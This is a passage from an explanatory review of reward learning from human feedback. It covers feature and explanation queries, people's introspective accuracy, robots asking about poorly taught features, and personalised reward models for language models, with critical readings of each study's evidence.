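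| Compared with the comparison-only group | Feature answers | Feature answers and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Oddly, the query with more parts appeared to be the easier of the two. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. That may be right, but these participants had to give the feature answers as well, and with 12 people per group, the difference could easily come from who was in which group. A non-significant result in groups this small also doesn't establish that the extra questions added no burden.

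The larger limitation is that participants didn't judge the mushrooms by their own taste. They learned to read a printed reward function, used it to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, and answered accordingly, so the features that mattered were on the page in front of them. The study therefore shows that people can convey a reward they already know by answering these questions, but it can't show whether they know what drives their own choices or what they would leave out when describing them.

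### Do people know why they chose?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can tell which features decided their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When explaining their choice, people described differences in the stockings, and no one mentioned position.

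In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes that experiment and reports a new one on the kind of comparison used to train language models. Fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. Other justifications still matched the original choice.

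This is good evidence that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. It is weaker evidence that the reasons they ordinarily give are wrong, because the page had misled them about what they chose, and many of them probably had no strong view about two unfamiliar texts.

A more direct test compares the weights people report with the weights that best fit their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw the same choices,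 and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers seem to have known something that wasn't evident from their choices. But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

The results for school choice were less encouraging. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) found average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between reported and fitted weights, and the two sets of weights predicted different schools in 16% to 21% of decisions. Measurement error explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. In their first study, simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for real participants. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for homes and films, because Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people for each attribute, while Morris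 and colleagues correlated them across attributes for each person.

On balance, these results are fairly encouraging for feature queries, because a forager only has to say which features mattered and in which direction. That is easier than reporting exact weights. I expect her answers to be least reliable when the options are unfamiliar and her preference is weak. Both studies showed participants a list of attributes, so neither tested whether people can remember what matters to them.

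### What people leave unsaid

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this by asking MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already faced. The students then ticked the relevant items on a list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 items on average, and 7.6 of these matched nothing they had written down. 71% of the students had left out at least one of the objectives they later ranked in their own top five, though people may also tick things they hardly care about when given a ready-made list.

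Explaining one choice between two mushrooms is a smaller task, so people may omit less. But the students often cared about what they omitted, and the swapping method would treat those omissions as signs of indifference.

The harm from omitting a feature depends on whether the two options differ on it. Suppose both mushrooms are edible and the forager doesn't mention poison. Peng and colleagues swap only values that appear in the pair, so the swap changes nothing. They also considered a stronger assumption, that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant whatever its value. Under that assumption, they could record that she would still want her green mushroom if it were poisonous.

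The cautious version fails when A is edible and B is poisonous. If the forager says only that she likes green, perhaps because the poison is too obvious to mention, the program records that she prefers a poisonous green mushroom to an edible brown one. Her feature answers may not prevent this, because the predictor for edibility can learn that edible is better while the final layer gives edibility a weight of zero, and this combination fits everything she has told the program. The program could catch the problem by looking for features she expressed a preference about but left out of her description, and asking her about those again.

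A checklist reduces forgetting, because people see every option before they leave one blank. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of robot paths and asked people to tick their reasons from a list that included "safe clearance" and "smoothness". Their training still treats a blank box as "not a reason". The robot reached its goal in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% when it learned from the task reward alone, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons and how much from the preferences.

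The learned reward would also be less accurate if the program inferred nothing from the features people leave unmentioned. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on pairs of cubes in which colour and size always went together, then swapped the colours. On one task, a reward learned from comparisons alone ranked 60% of the new pairs correctly. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" through a loss adapted from Peng and colleagues' feature loss, but without their swaps, raised this only to 62%. Assuming that only size mattered, by requiring everything unrelated to the stated reason to contribute equally to both options, raised it to 82%.

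A program generated the reasons in that test, and they were always correct and complete. Hwang and colleagues also ran a harder test in which several features could contribute to each preference but the stated reason named only one. They compared the strict rule with a looser one, which allows unmentioned features to count but favors giving them less weight than the stated reason. The looser rule did better on both tasks, with 79% against 71% on one and 90% against 76% on the other. When people give only their main reason, it is probably safer to assume that the features they leave out mattered less than to assume those features didn't matter at all.

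## Finding the features that a person's teaching left unclear

People leave things out of demonstrations as well as explanations, so a feature such as distance from the laptop can end up poorly taught. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot look for such features in the demonstrations it already has, name them to the person, and ask for more demonstrations. Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with preference queries. Both methods start from a list of named features and can't find a feature that is missing from it. An engineer could write the list, or a language model could propose it, as in the ALGAE method.

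### What the spread of a feature reveals

A person who is trying to keep the cup away from the laptop will manage it in most demonstrations, so the feature's values will be close together. If the person isn't thinking about the laptop, the values will be more spread out. The robot measures this spread with the sample variance of each feature:

σᵢ² = Σⱼ (φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)² / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of demonstrations and φ̄ᵢ is the feature's average across them. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes earlier robotics work that also used consistency across demonstrations to find the variables relevant to a task. Merker and colleagues treat inconsistency as a reason to ask the person, whereas standard methods would take it as evidence that the feature has little weight.

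A variance means little by itself because features have different ranges. To calibrate it, the program simulates a demonstrator for every subset of the features. Each one attends only to the features in its subset and gives 20 demonstrations. The program repeatedly samples ten of these and computes the variances. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who didn't.

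The robot then looks for the set of poorly taught features that best explains the variances it observed. Suppose the observed laptop variance is six times as likely if the person ignored the laptop, and the observed tilt variance is ten times as likely if they paid attention to tilt. If all sets were equally likely beforehand, the set containing only the laptop is now six times as probable as the empty set and ten times as probable as the set containing both laptop and tilt.

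This calculation treats the features' variances as independent, which they often aren't. If the person sits next to the laptop, keeping the cup away from the person also keeps the cup's distance from the laptop steady, and the robot may wrongly conclude that the person attended to both. The layout of the scene can also hide a feature that the teaching left unclear. If the laptop is in a far corner, every path may pass it at about the same distance, whatever the person cares about. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant during teaching among the causes of poor teaching, but a test for high variance could easily miss them.

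### Filtering out the apple

The distance to an apple on the table will also vary widely, because nobody is controlling it. Variance can't distinguish this irrelevant feature from the poorly taught laptop feature, so Merker and colleagues ask OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 which features matter. The prompt describes the scene, lists all eight features and asks about one at a time. The model should label a feature relevant only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and irrelevant if this is unclear. The robot drops the features labeled irrelevant before it examines any variances.

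The filter relies on what a typical person cares about, but the robot is supposed to learn one particular person's preferences. Someone who is about to eat the apple might not want coffee carried over it, and the robot would never ask. The test was also easy, because few people would mind how close the cup came to a fork or a marker, and the prompt mentioned that the cup was fragile and at risk of slipping. It therefore provides little evidence about borderline features.

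The opposite error is less serious. If the person doesn't mind the laptop, the robot will ask an unnecessary question, though being asked may lead the person to think the laptop ought to matter. Merker and colleagues propose that a future version ask whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

### Asking for more demonstrations

The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on it while demonstrating the task again. A person who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt. If the robot treated the old and new demonstrations alike, the new ones would weaken what it had learned about tilt. It therefore fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations but uses the per-feature β from the demonstration formula to assume a different pattern of attention in the old and new ones.

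| Demonstrations | β for the laptop | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | High |
| Extra, after the robot names the laptop | High | Low |

In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then received up to five more. Whichever one of the four task-relevant features was neglected, asking about the diagnosed feature recovered more reward than asking about random ones. The advantage also held for all six pairs of neglected features, though its size varied. With the four distractors added, asking about the diagnosed features matched or beat asking about random ones in every case.

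### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The original demonstrations were the same for everyone and neglected either the laptop or the person. For each feature, each participant gave three new demonstrations under three kinds of request. The experimenters measured how much the new demonstrations changed normalised reward, the score based on the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest.

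| How the robot asked | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| First showed how it would carry the mug | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but an increase of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range between the best and worst test trajectories. The robot also used the separate attention patterns only when it had named a feature, so the comparison combines two changes. Without those patterns, the demonstrations given after naming lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When the experimenters applied the patterns to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. With 12 people, the study could have missed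 a modest benefit from the explanation itself.

The explanations changed what people did. Most participants reported emphasising the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. But average distance from the laptop was almost the same with the explanation (0.380) as without guidance (0.378). The request to focus on "distance to the laptop" was ambiguous because it didn't specify what kind of demonstration the robot needed. Some people demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could.

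Workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.480), perhaps because participants had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five people preferred the version that named the feature, five preferred seeing the robot's planned path, and two preferred no guidance.

### Building the informed prior

Preference queries spare the person the physical work of moving an arm. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual way to combine them with demonstrations. The demonstrations give the robot an initial belief, a probability distribution over the weights, and the person's answers refine it. If the person neglected the laptop in the demonstrations, the initial belief may give high probability to a wrong weight for it, and the robot then has to use its first questions to correct the error.

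In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot corrects its belief about the reward weights before asking anything. It draws sample weights from the belief and summarises them as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance describes how uncertain the robot is about each weight and how the weights vary together. Its inverse is the precision, which is high where the robot is confident. The robot then edits the mean and precision separately for each kind of feature.

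| Kind of feature | New mean | New precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught (o) | μₒ, as learned | Σₒₒ⁻¹, from the learned covariance |
| Poorly taught (u) | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant (ε) | 0 | λₗ for each feature l |

The precision between different groups is zero. Substituting these values into the formula for a Gaussian gives the informed prior:

P(w) ∝ exp(−½[(wₒ − μₒ)ᵀ Σₒₒ⁻¹ (wₒ − μₒ) + Σₗ λₗwₗ²])

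The second sum runs over the irrelevant features.

For the well-taught features, the first term is the Gaussian that the demonstrations produced for those features' weights, averaged over the values they suggested for the other weights. The robot therefore keeps what it learned about tilt without assuming that its weight for the laptop feature was right.

The poorly taught weights do not affect the formula because their precision is zero, which makes their term zero whatever values they take. The prior on these weights is therefore flat, favouring no value over another, and the zero in the mean column has no effect. A flat distribution over all numbers would not have a finite total, but the method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, which keeps the range finite.

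For an irrelevant feature, λₗwₗ² grows as the weight moves away from zero, so weights near zero are the most probable. To set λₗ, the program asks GPT-5.2 ten times whether the feature matters. If most of the answers are no, λₗ is the share of no answers multiplied by the median precision of the well-taught features. Ten no answers make the robot about as confident that the apple doesn't matter as it typically is about a well-taught feature, and six give 60% of that precision. Unlike deleting the feature, this method lets later answers change its weight.

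### Why the questions turn to the laptop

The robot chooses its next question by information gain, a rule that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, applied to preference queries:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights the robot considers possible. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

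For example, suppose the robot is confident that the person wants the cup upright but thinks they are equally likely to want it far from the laptop or close to it. In the first two questions below, the better path's reward is 3 higher, so the person picks that path with probability 0.95.

| The two paths differ in | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
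| Tilt only | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Distance from the laptop only | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The tilt question is useless because the robot can probably predict the answer already, and so is a choice between two identical paths, because the person can only guess. The robot picks the laptop question without being instructed to ask about laptops, because the informed prior leaves it uncertain about the laptop and confident about the other features.

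If misleading demonstrations had made the robot 95% sure that the person wants the cup close to the laptop, the information gain from the laptop question would fall to 0.17, so the robot might ask about another feature first. Even if it did ask about the laptop and the person picked the path further away, the robot would become only 51% sure that they want distance, compared with 95% for the robot with the flat prior.

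### What an explanation does to the answer

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is asking about. People then give it more attention, so Merker and colleagues add an attention parameter βₗ for each feature to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(Σₗ βₗwₗφₗ(A)) / [exp(Σₗ βₗwₗφₗ(A)) + exp(Σₗ βₗwₗφₗ(B))]

Every βₗ has the same positive value unless there is an explanation, in which case only the poorly taught features keep that value. The βₗ for each other feature becomes zero, as if the person couldn't see that feature.

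Suppose path A stays further from the laptop but tilts the cup, and path B does the reverse. A person who has just been asked to focus on the laptop picks A. If the robot assumes the person paid equal attention to both features, it might conclude that distance from the laptop matters more than spilled coffee. If β is zero for tilt, the robot learns only that the person wants distance from the laptop, and its belief about tilt doesn't change.

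With this protection, however, the answer can't show how much tilt the person would accept for extra distance. Questions about such tradeoffs require the person to consider both features at once.

The error in the weights grows with the number of questions. If the person always chooses the path further from the laptop, a larger laptop weight makes those answers more probable, so the estimate rises. But the weight vector has a maximum length of 1, so a larger laptop weight limits how large the others can be. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 on an upright cup and 0.6 on distance from the laptop. If the estimated laptop weight rises to 0.95, the weight on an upright cup can be at most 0.31. One unit of distance is worth 0.75 units of uprightness to the person, but the robot would value it at about three.

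### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in two simulated scenes, the coffee table and a kitchen in which an arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. They tested every case in which one or two of a scene's four relevant features were neglected, which made ten configurations per scene and 20 in all.

Averaged over the 20, the informed prior scored 13.0% above standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% above it after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the kitchen, when the demonstrations had neglected both distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Because this is the best result of many comparisons, the averages are a better guide to what to expect.

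In comparisons between versions, correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method did, so removing false beliefs about the poorly taught features accounted for much of the rest of the gain. Aiming questions at the poorly taught features while keeping the misleading belief was also slower than using the informed prior. The Gaussian summary alone did worse than the standard method, so the edits more than made up for the detail it lost.

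Mistakes in the diagnosis set the robot back at first, because when it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded a good weight and had to relearn it from the person's answers.

Explanations had mixed results with simulated people. When one feature was poorly taught, the performance of the informed prior with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, possibly because the robot was losing the balance between features. When two features were poorly taught, the informed prior performed about as well with explanations as without them. With explanations, the standard method leveled off at a lower score than it reached without them, partly because the answers no longer corrected false weights on the distractors.

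### A two-by-two study

Merker and colleagues tested the prior and the explanations on 12 people in the coffee scene. Every participant tried both the standard and the informed prior, each with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions after demonstrations that neglected the laptop and ten after demonstrations that neglected the person, or 80 questions per participant.

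| Measure | Effect of the informed prior | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward after ten questions | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of answering | No significant effect (p = 0.166) | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding what the question was for | No significant effect (p = 0.382) | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Expressing what the robot needed to learn | No significant effect (p = 0.323) | No significant effect (p = 0.113) |
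| Workload | No significant effect (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |

The prior and the explanation improved the reward by similar amounts when used alone, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (interaction p = 0.002). Participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). Some participants liked knowing what to look at, but one "liked balancing the [features]" without such guidance and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

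The null result on expression is hard to interpret because the two survey items behind it measured whether the questions seemed relevant, not whether people felt able to convey what they wanted. One item was about whether the questions covered important parts of the task, and the other was about whether they wasted effort on things that didn't matter.

With the standard prior, explanations helped real people but hindered simulated ones, probably because the simulated person attends to every feature equally well without help, so an explanation can only take information away. Real people find it hard to compare two moving arms on four features at once, and an explanation makes this easier. The study stopped at ten questions, so it can't show whether the loss of balance would have hindered them too after more questions.

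### What the participants did not have to supply

A simulated demonstrator who ignored one feature produced the demonstrations in this study, so none came from the participants. Every participant started from the same belief, generated with a single random seed. The small p-values therefore show that the 12 people responded consistently to the same starting errors, but the study didn't test how the method would handle the varied errors in demonstrations from 12 different people.

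The experimenters also told participants the four objectives (keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid the laptop and the person) and repeated them before each condition. They gave the robot the correct division of features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The study therefore tests how well questions recover the weights on objectives that the experimenters chose. It doesn't test whether the participants themselves cared about those objectives, or whether variance and a language model would have found the right features to ask about. The study with the real arm has the same limits, since the explanation always named the correct feature and everyone knew the objectives.

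The robot doesn't measure attention either. It assumes that an explanation makes a person consider only the named feature, but the participant who preferred to balance the features suggests that this isn't always true. Wrong assumptions about people can seriously harm reward learning. In simulated tests, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small errors in the model of the person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward in the worst case. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Nobody has shown whether the attention model meets those conditions.

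Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, so that in later questions the person weighs the laptop against the other features. This would directly address the loss of balance, but they haven't tested when to widen the explanation or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

Correctly identifying which feature was left unclear also doesn't fix a badly measured feature. Merker and colleagues ran learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife. When the demonstrations had neglected a cat, the standard method took the knife closer to the cat than the informed prior did. For the stove, the methods' scores differed more than some of their paths visibly did. The stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still appear well clear of it.

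## Learning shared features and personal weights from comparisons

The methods for finding poorly taught features all begin with a list of named features. A neural network can also learn features directly from people's comparisons, without anyone naming them. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) did this for a simulated car that shares a road with another driver.

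Katz and colleagues started with four hand-coded reward features for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight down the road and avoiding collisions. Earlier work with similar features had produced almost the same driving for everyone, so they added a fifth feature, the output of a small network that takes as input the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network and the weights on all five features together, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts the person's choices.

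Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories, of which 70 trained the network and 30 helped select the best training runs. On 75 further pairs, the fifth feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features already predicted best.

Each driver had a separate network, which could learn from only that driver's 70 answers. A shared network could have used all 1,050, but Katz and colleagues left a "universal feature" to future work. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn a set of shared features for language models and give each person their own weights over them.

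### One reward for two people who disagree

Developers usually train a language model's reward on comparisons pooled from many people, without distinguishing between the people. Suppose Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones. Given a short and a long answer to the same question, Ana picks the short one with probability 0.95 and Ben picks it with probability 0.05. Half of their pooled choices are for the short answer, so the best-fitting reward scores the two answers equally, as it would if neither of them cared about length.

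Barreto and colleagues describe the cost as a game. A player who must choose an answer before knowing who will judge it can satisfy that person only half the time, whichever answer the player picks. A player who knows the person first gives Ana the short answer and Ben the long one, and succeeds 95% of the time. If p is the probability that a person prefers the first answer, the two success rates are:

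- person unknown: max(E[p], 1 − E[p])
- person known: E[max(p, 1 − p)]

E is the average over people. The second rate is never lower than the first, and the two are equal when everyone leans the same way. The whole gain therefore comes from people who disagree with the majority.

### Shared features and personal weights

The reward that person h gives to response y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

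The d features in φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights w_h are personal. One feature, length, is enough to model Ana and Ben, with a weight of −3 for Ana and +3 for Ben. If the long answer scores 1 higher than the short one on that feature, its reward is 3 lower for Ana and 3 higher for Ben, which gives the probabilities above.

Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. They built it from Gemma 1.1 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, by replacing its final layer with d outputs. The training data are ordinary comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous code for the rater. Training minimises

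loss(θ, W) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(w_h · [φ_θ(x, y⁺) − φ_θ(x, y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the response the rater chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and N is the number of comparisons. The network's parameters are θ, and W contains all the raters' weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability. The paper's printed loss omits σ, although its definition of the model includes it. Each of Ana's comparisons changes her own weights and the shared features, but not Ben's weights.

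The number of features has to be limited because, with too many, the network could effectively learn a separate reward for each rater, and those features would be of little use for anyone else.

When a new person arrives, the program keeps θ fixed and minimises the same loss over that person's weights alone:

w_new = argmin over w of −Σ log σ(w · Δφᵢ)

Δφᵢ is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses in comparison i. Fitting the weights is a logistic regression problem, which is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Each step adds α(1 − P)Δφ to the weights, where α is the step size and P is the model's predicted probability of the person's choice. If the weights start at zero and the chosen response is 2 higher on one feature and 1 lower on another, P is 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves the two weights to 0.1 and −0.05.

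Adapting to a new person only fits weights on the existing features, so it can't add a feature. If the person cares about something that didn't affect the raters' choices, the network couldn't have learned it from those choices, and the feature may be missing.

### Why the number of raters matters

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. They rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With m raters who each judge n comparisons, and for any fixed model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

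|L_population − L_training| ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across a person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between measures how much each person's average loss varies across people.

Ana's hundred comparisons all reflect her taste, so they are not independent observations. The proof instead treats each rater's average loss over n comparisons as a single observation, with variance V_within/n + V_between. It applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces V_within/n but not V_between.

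For illustration, let V_within be 0.04, V_between be 0.01 and δ be 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

Every row except the unlimited case uses 6,000 comparisons. The bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater, though Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible.

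Another difficulty is that one comparison can't determine a person's 32 weights. To apply the theory to new people, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of weights as part of the model, which first collects some comparisons from each person to fit them. "One comparison per rater" then means one beyond those initial comparisons. In practice, the result favours recruiting many raters and asking each for only enough comparisons to fit their weights reasonably well.

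A second bound covers the model that training selects. It has the same form, but g also grows with the logarithm of the size of the class of models that training can choose from. Models that distinguish between people form a larger class, so they may need more data. Distinguishing between people lowers the best achievable loss only when people disagree, but the reduction can then outweigh the need for more data.

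The second bound is more useful as guidance than as a guarantee, because the paper's general limit on that logarithm is proportional to the product of the number of users, the number of prompts, and the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Both bounds also assume that the raters come from the same population as the eventual users. In a simulation that broke this assumption, accuracy fell for the personalised model and fell much more for a single shared reward.

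### Tests with simulated people

The main experiments used prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs. Barreto and colleagues simulated the preferences. They wrote programs to measure 13 text features, including response length, the share of adverbs, and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each feature, so there were 8,192 possible sets of preferences. The network was trained only on the simulated people's choices and had to learn its own features.

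In the standard set-up, 60 people supplied the training comparisons and 500 others tested the result. Each person liked any given feature with probability 0.7.

| Model | Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | None | 62.6% |
| Personal weights on that reward's internal features | 10 | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 5 | 58.9% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 10 | 70.5% |
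| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 30 | 76.6% |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 90 | 79.0% |

Personalisation clearly helped after ten comparisons, but the shared reward would have worked better for a person who gave only five. The figure for 30 comparisons has a wide 99% confidence interval, about 8 percentage points either way.

Barreto and colleagues take the second row as evidence that a network can't learn the features behind people's disagreements unless training distinguishes between raters. That is plausible, but the difference in accuracy could come partly from the number of weights, because the model in that row had to fit 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, while their model had to fit 32.

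Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did about as well as chance when asked to predict a person's next choice from ten earlier ones in the prompt. When the simulated person cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63.4% with no examples and 62.0% with ten, so its predictions probably reflected a general standard for a good answer rather than the examples. Newer models may make better use of the examples.

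Another test used the rewards to pick the best of up to 40 responses. The simulated people preferred the personalised model's pick more often than the shared reward's, and this advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

These people suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of shared features. For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models in place of people, eight on the UltraFeedback dataset and ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one of the reward models and adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, they had removed every pair on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test contained more disagreement than the original data. They conjecture that the advantage would be larger with individual people, because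 each reward model already averages over many people's preferences.

### Do personal weights help with real people?

Two other groups proposed nearly the same architecture at about the same time. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each question to reduce uncertainty about a new person's weights, and need 10 to 20 answers from that person. In their test with real users, people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from personal weights and how much from a reward that would improve responses for everyone.

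*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported larger gains in predicting choices. It used PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with various language models. For people outside the training set, the method's accuracy was 71%, compared with 61% for a single reward.

That result now looks unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. When they fixed this in their own runs, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model they started from. They attribute the higher published figures to this bug, citing correspondence with the LoRe team.

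Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal adjustment:

w_h = w̄ + δ_h

On 200 people from Community Alignment, a large preference dataset covering five countries, removing the personal adjustments (setting every δ_h to zero) made no detectable difference, even for people with over 250 comparisons. The shared part alone was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward. For 60 new people, fitting an adjustment to five comparisons lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%. Personalisation showed no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

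This result is the opposite of what Barreto and colleagues conjectured, but it isn't conclusive. The method did recover personal preferences that the experimenters had planted in the data, but they planted them in the pretrained model's internal representation of the text, the same representation the method uses to find preferences. The method kept that representation fixed, whereas Barreto and colleagues retrained the whole network. If that representation lacks the information that distinguishes people's tastes, no choice of weights could recover it.

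Poor estimates of the weights could also hide real differences between people. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, criticise earlier methods for estimating a single set of weights per person from very little data. Their method infers a probability distribution over each person's weights and gives uncertain reward estimates less influence during training. When they reran the two earlier methods on simulated people from PersonalLLM, both were less accurate overall than a single reward for everyone, while their own method was more accurate. They also report that it beat every alternative on PRISM, using a small language model that they retrained in full. PRISM may therefore contain personal preferences that can be learned, but so far the results depend on the method.

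### Features without names

Barreto et al. suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, because many different sets of features produce exactly the same rewards. Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. point out that a matching change in the weights can undo any invertible mixing of the features.

For example, suppose the true features are brevity and politeness, and Ana's weights on them are 4 and 0. A network could instead learn their sum and their difference, with weights of 2 and 2 for Ana. A response with a brevity of 3 and a politeness of 1 gets a reward of 12 either way:

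4 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 2 × (3 + 1) + 2 × (3 − 1) = 12

Ana cares only about brevity, but neither learned feature measures brevity on its own, and both of her weights are nonzero. No number of further comparisons could distinguish the two versions, because they predict the same choices.

Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, which removes much of this freedom but still leaves the features unnamed. The restriction also prevents a single feature from representing both Ana and Ben, because neither can have a negative weight on length. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation of people with opposing tastes, the restricted version with one feature scored 51%, while unrestricted weights scored 89%.

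A developer can still check for a concern they already have in mind by trying to reproduce it from the learned features, as Bobu and colleagues did with SIRL, but this can't show what else the features measure. With the formatting bug, for example, anyone would have been suspicious of a feature called "contains square brackets", but a developer could have mistaken an unnamed feature that predicted choices almost perfectly for a success.

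Katz and colleagues could partly interpret their driving feature by plotting it, since it had only four inputs. For one driver, the plots showed that the feature combined heading straight, avoiding the other car and staying on the road. They also showed that it couldn't distinguish being in front of the other car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between them. A reward for text can't be plotted this way, so Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared reward with directions for concepts such as confidence and repetition, which they computed from examples written by a language model. When a second model wrote the examples, the direction for repetition partly reversed, so the meaning of a label depended on which model was used.

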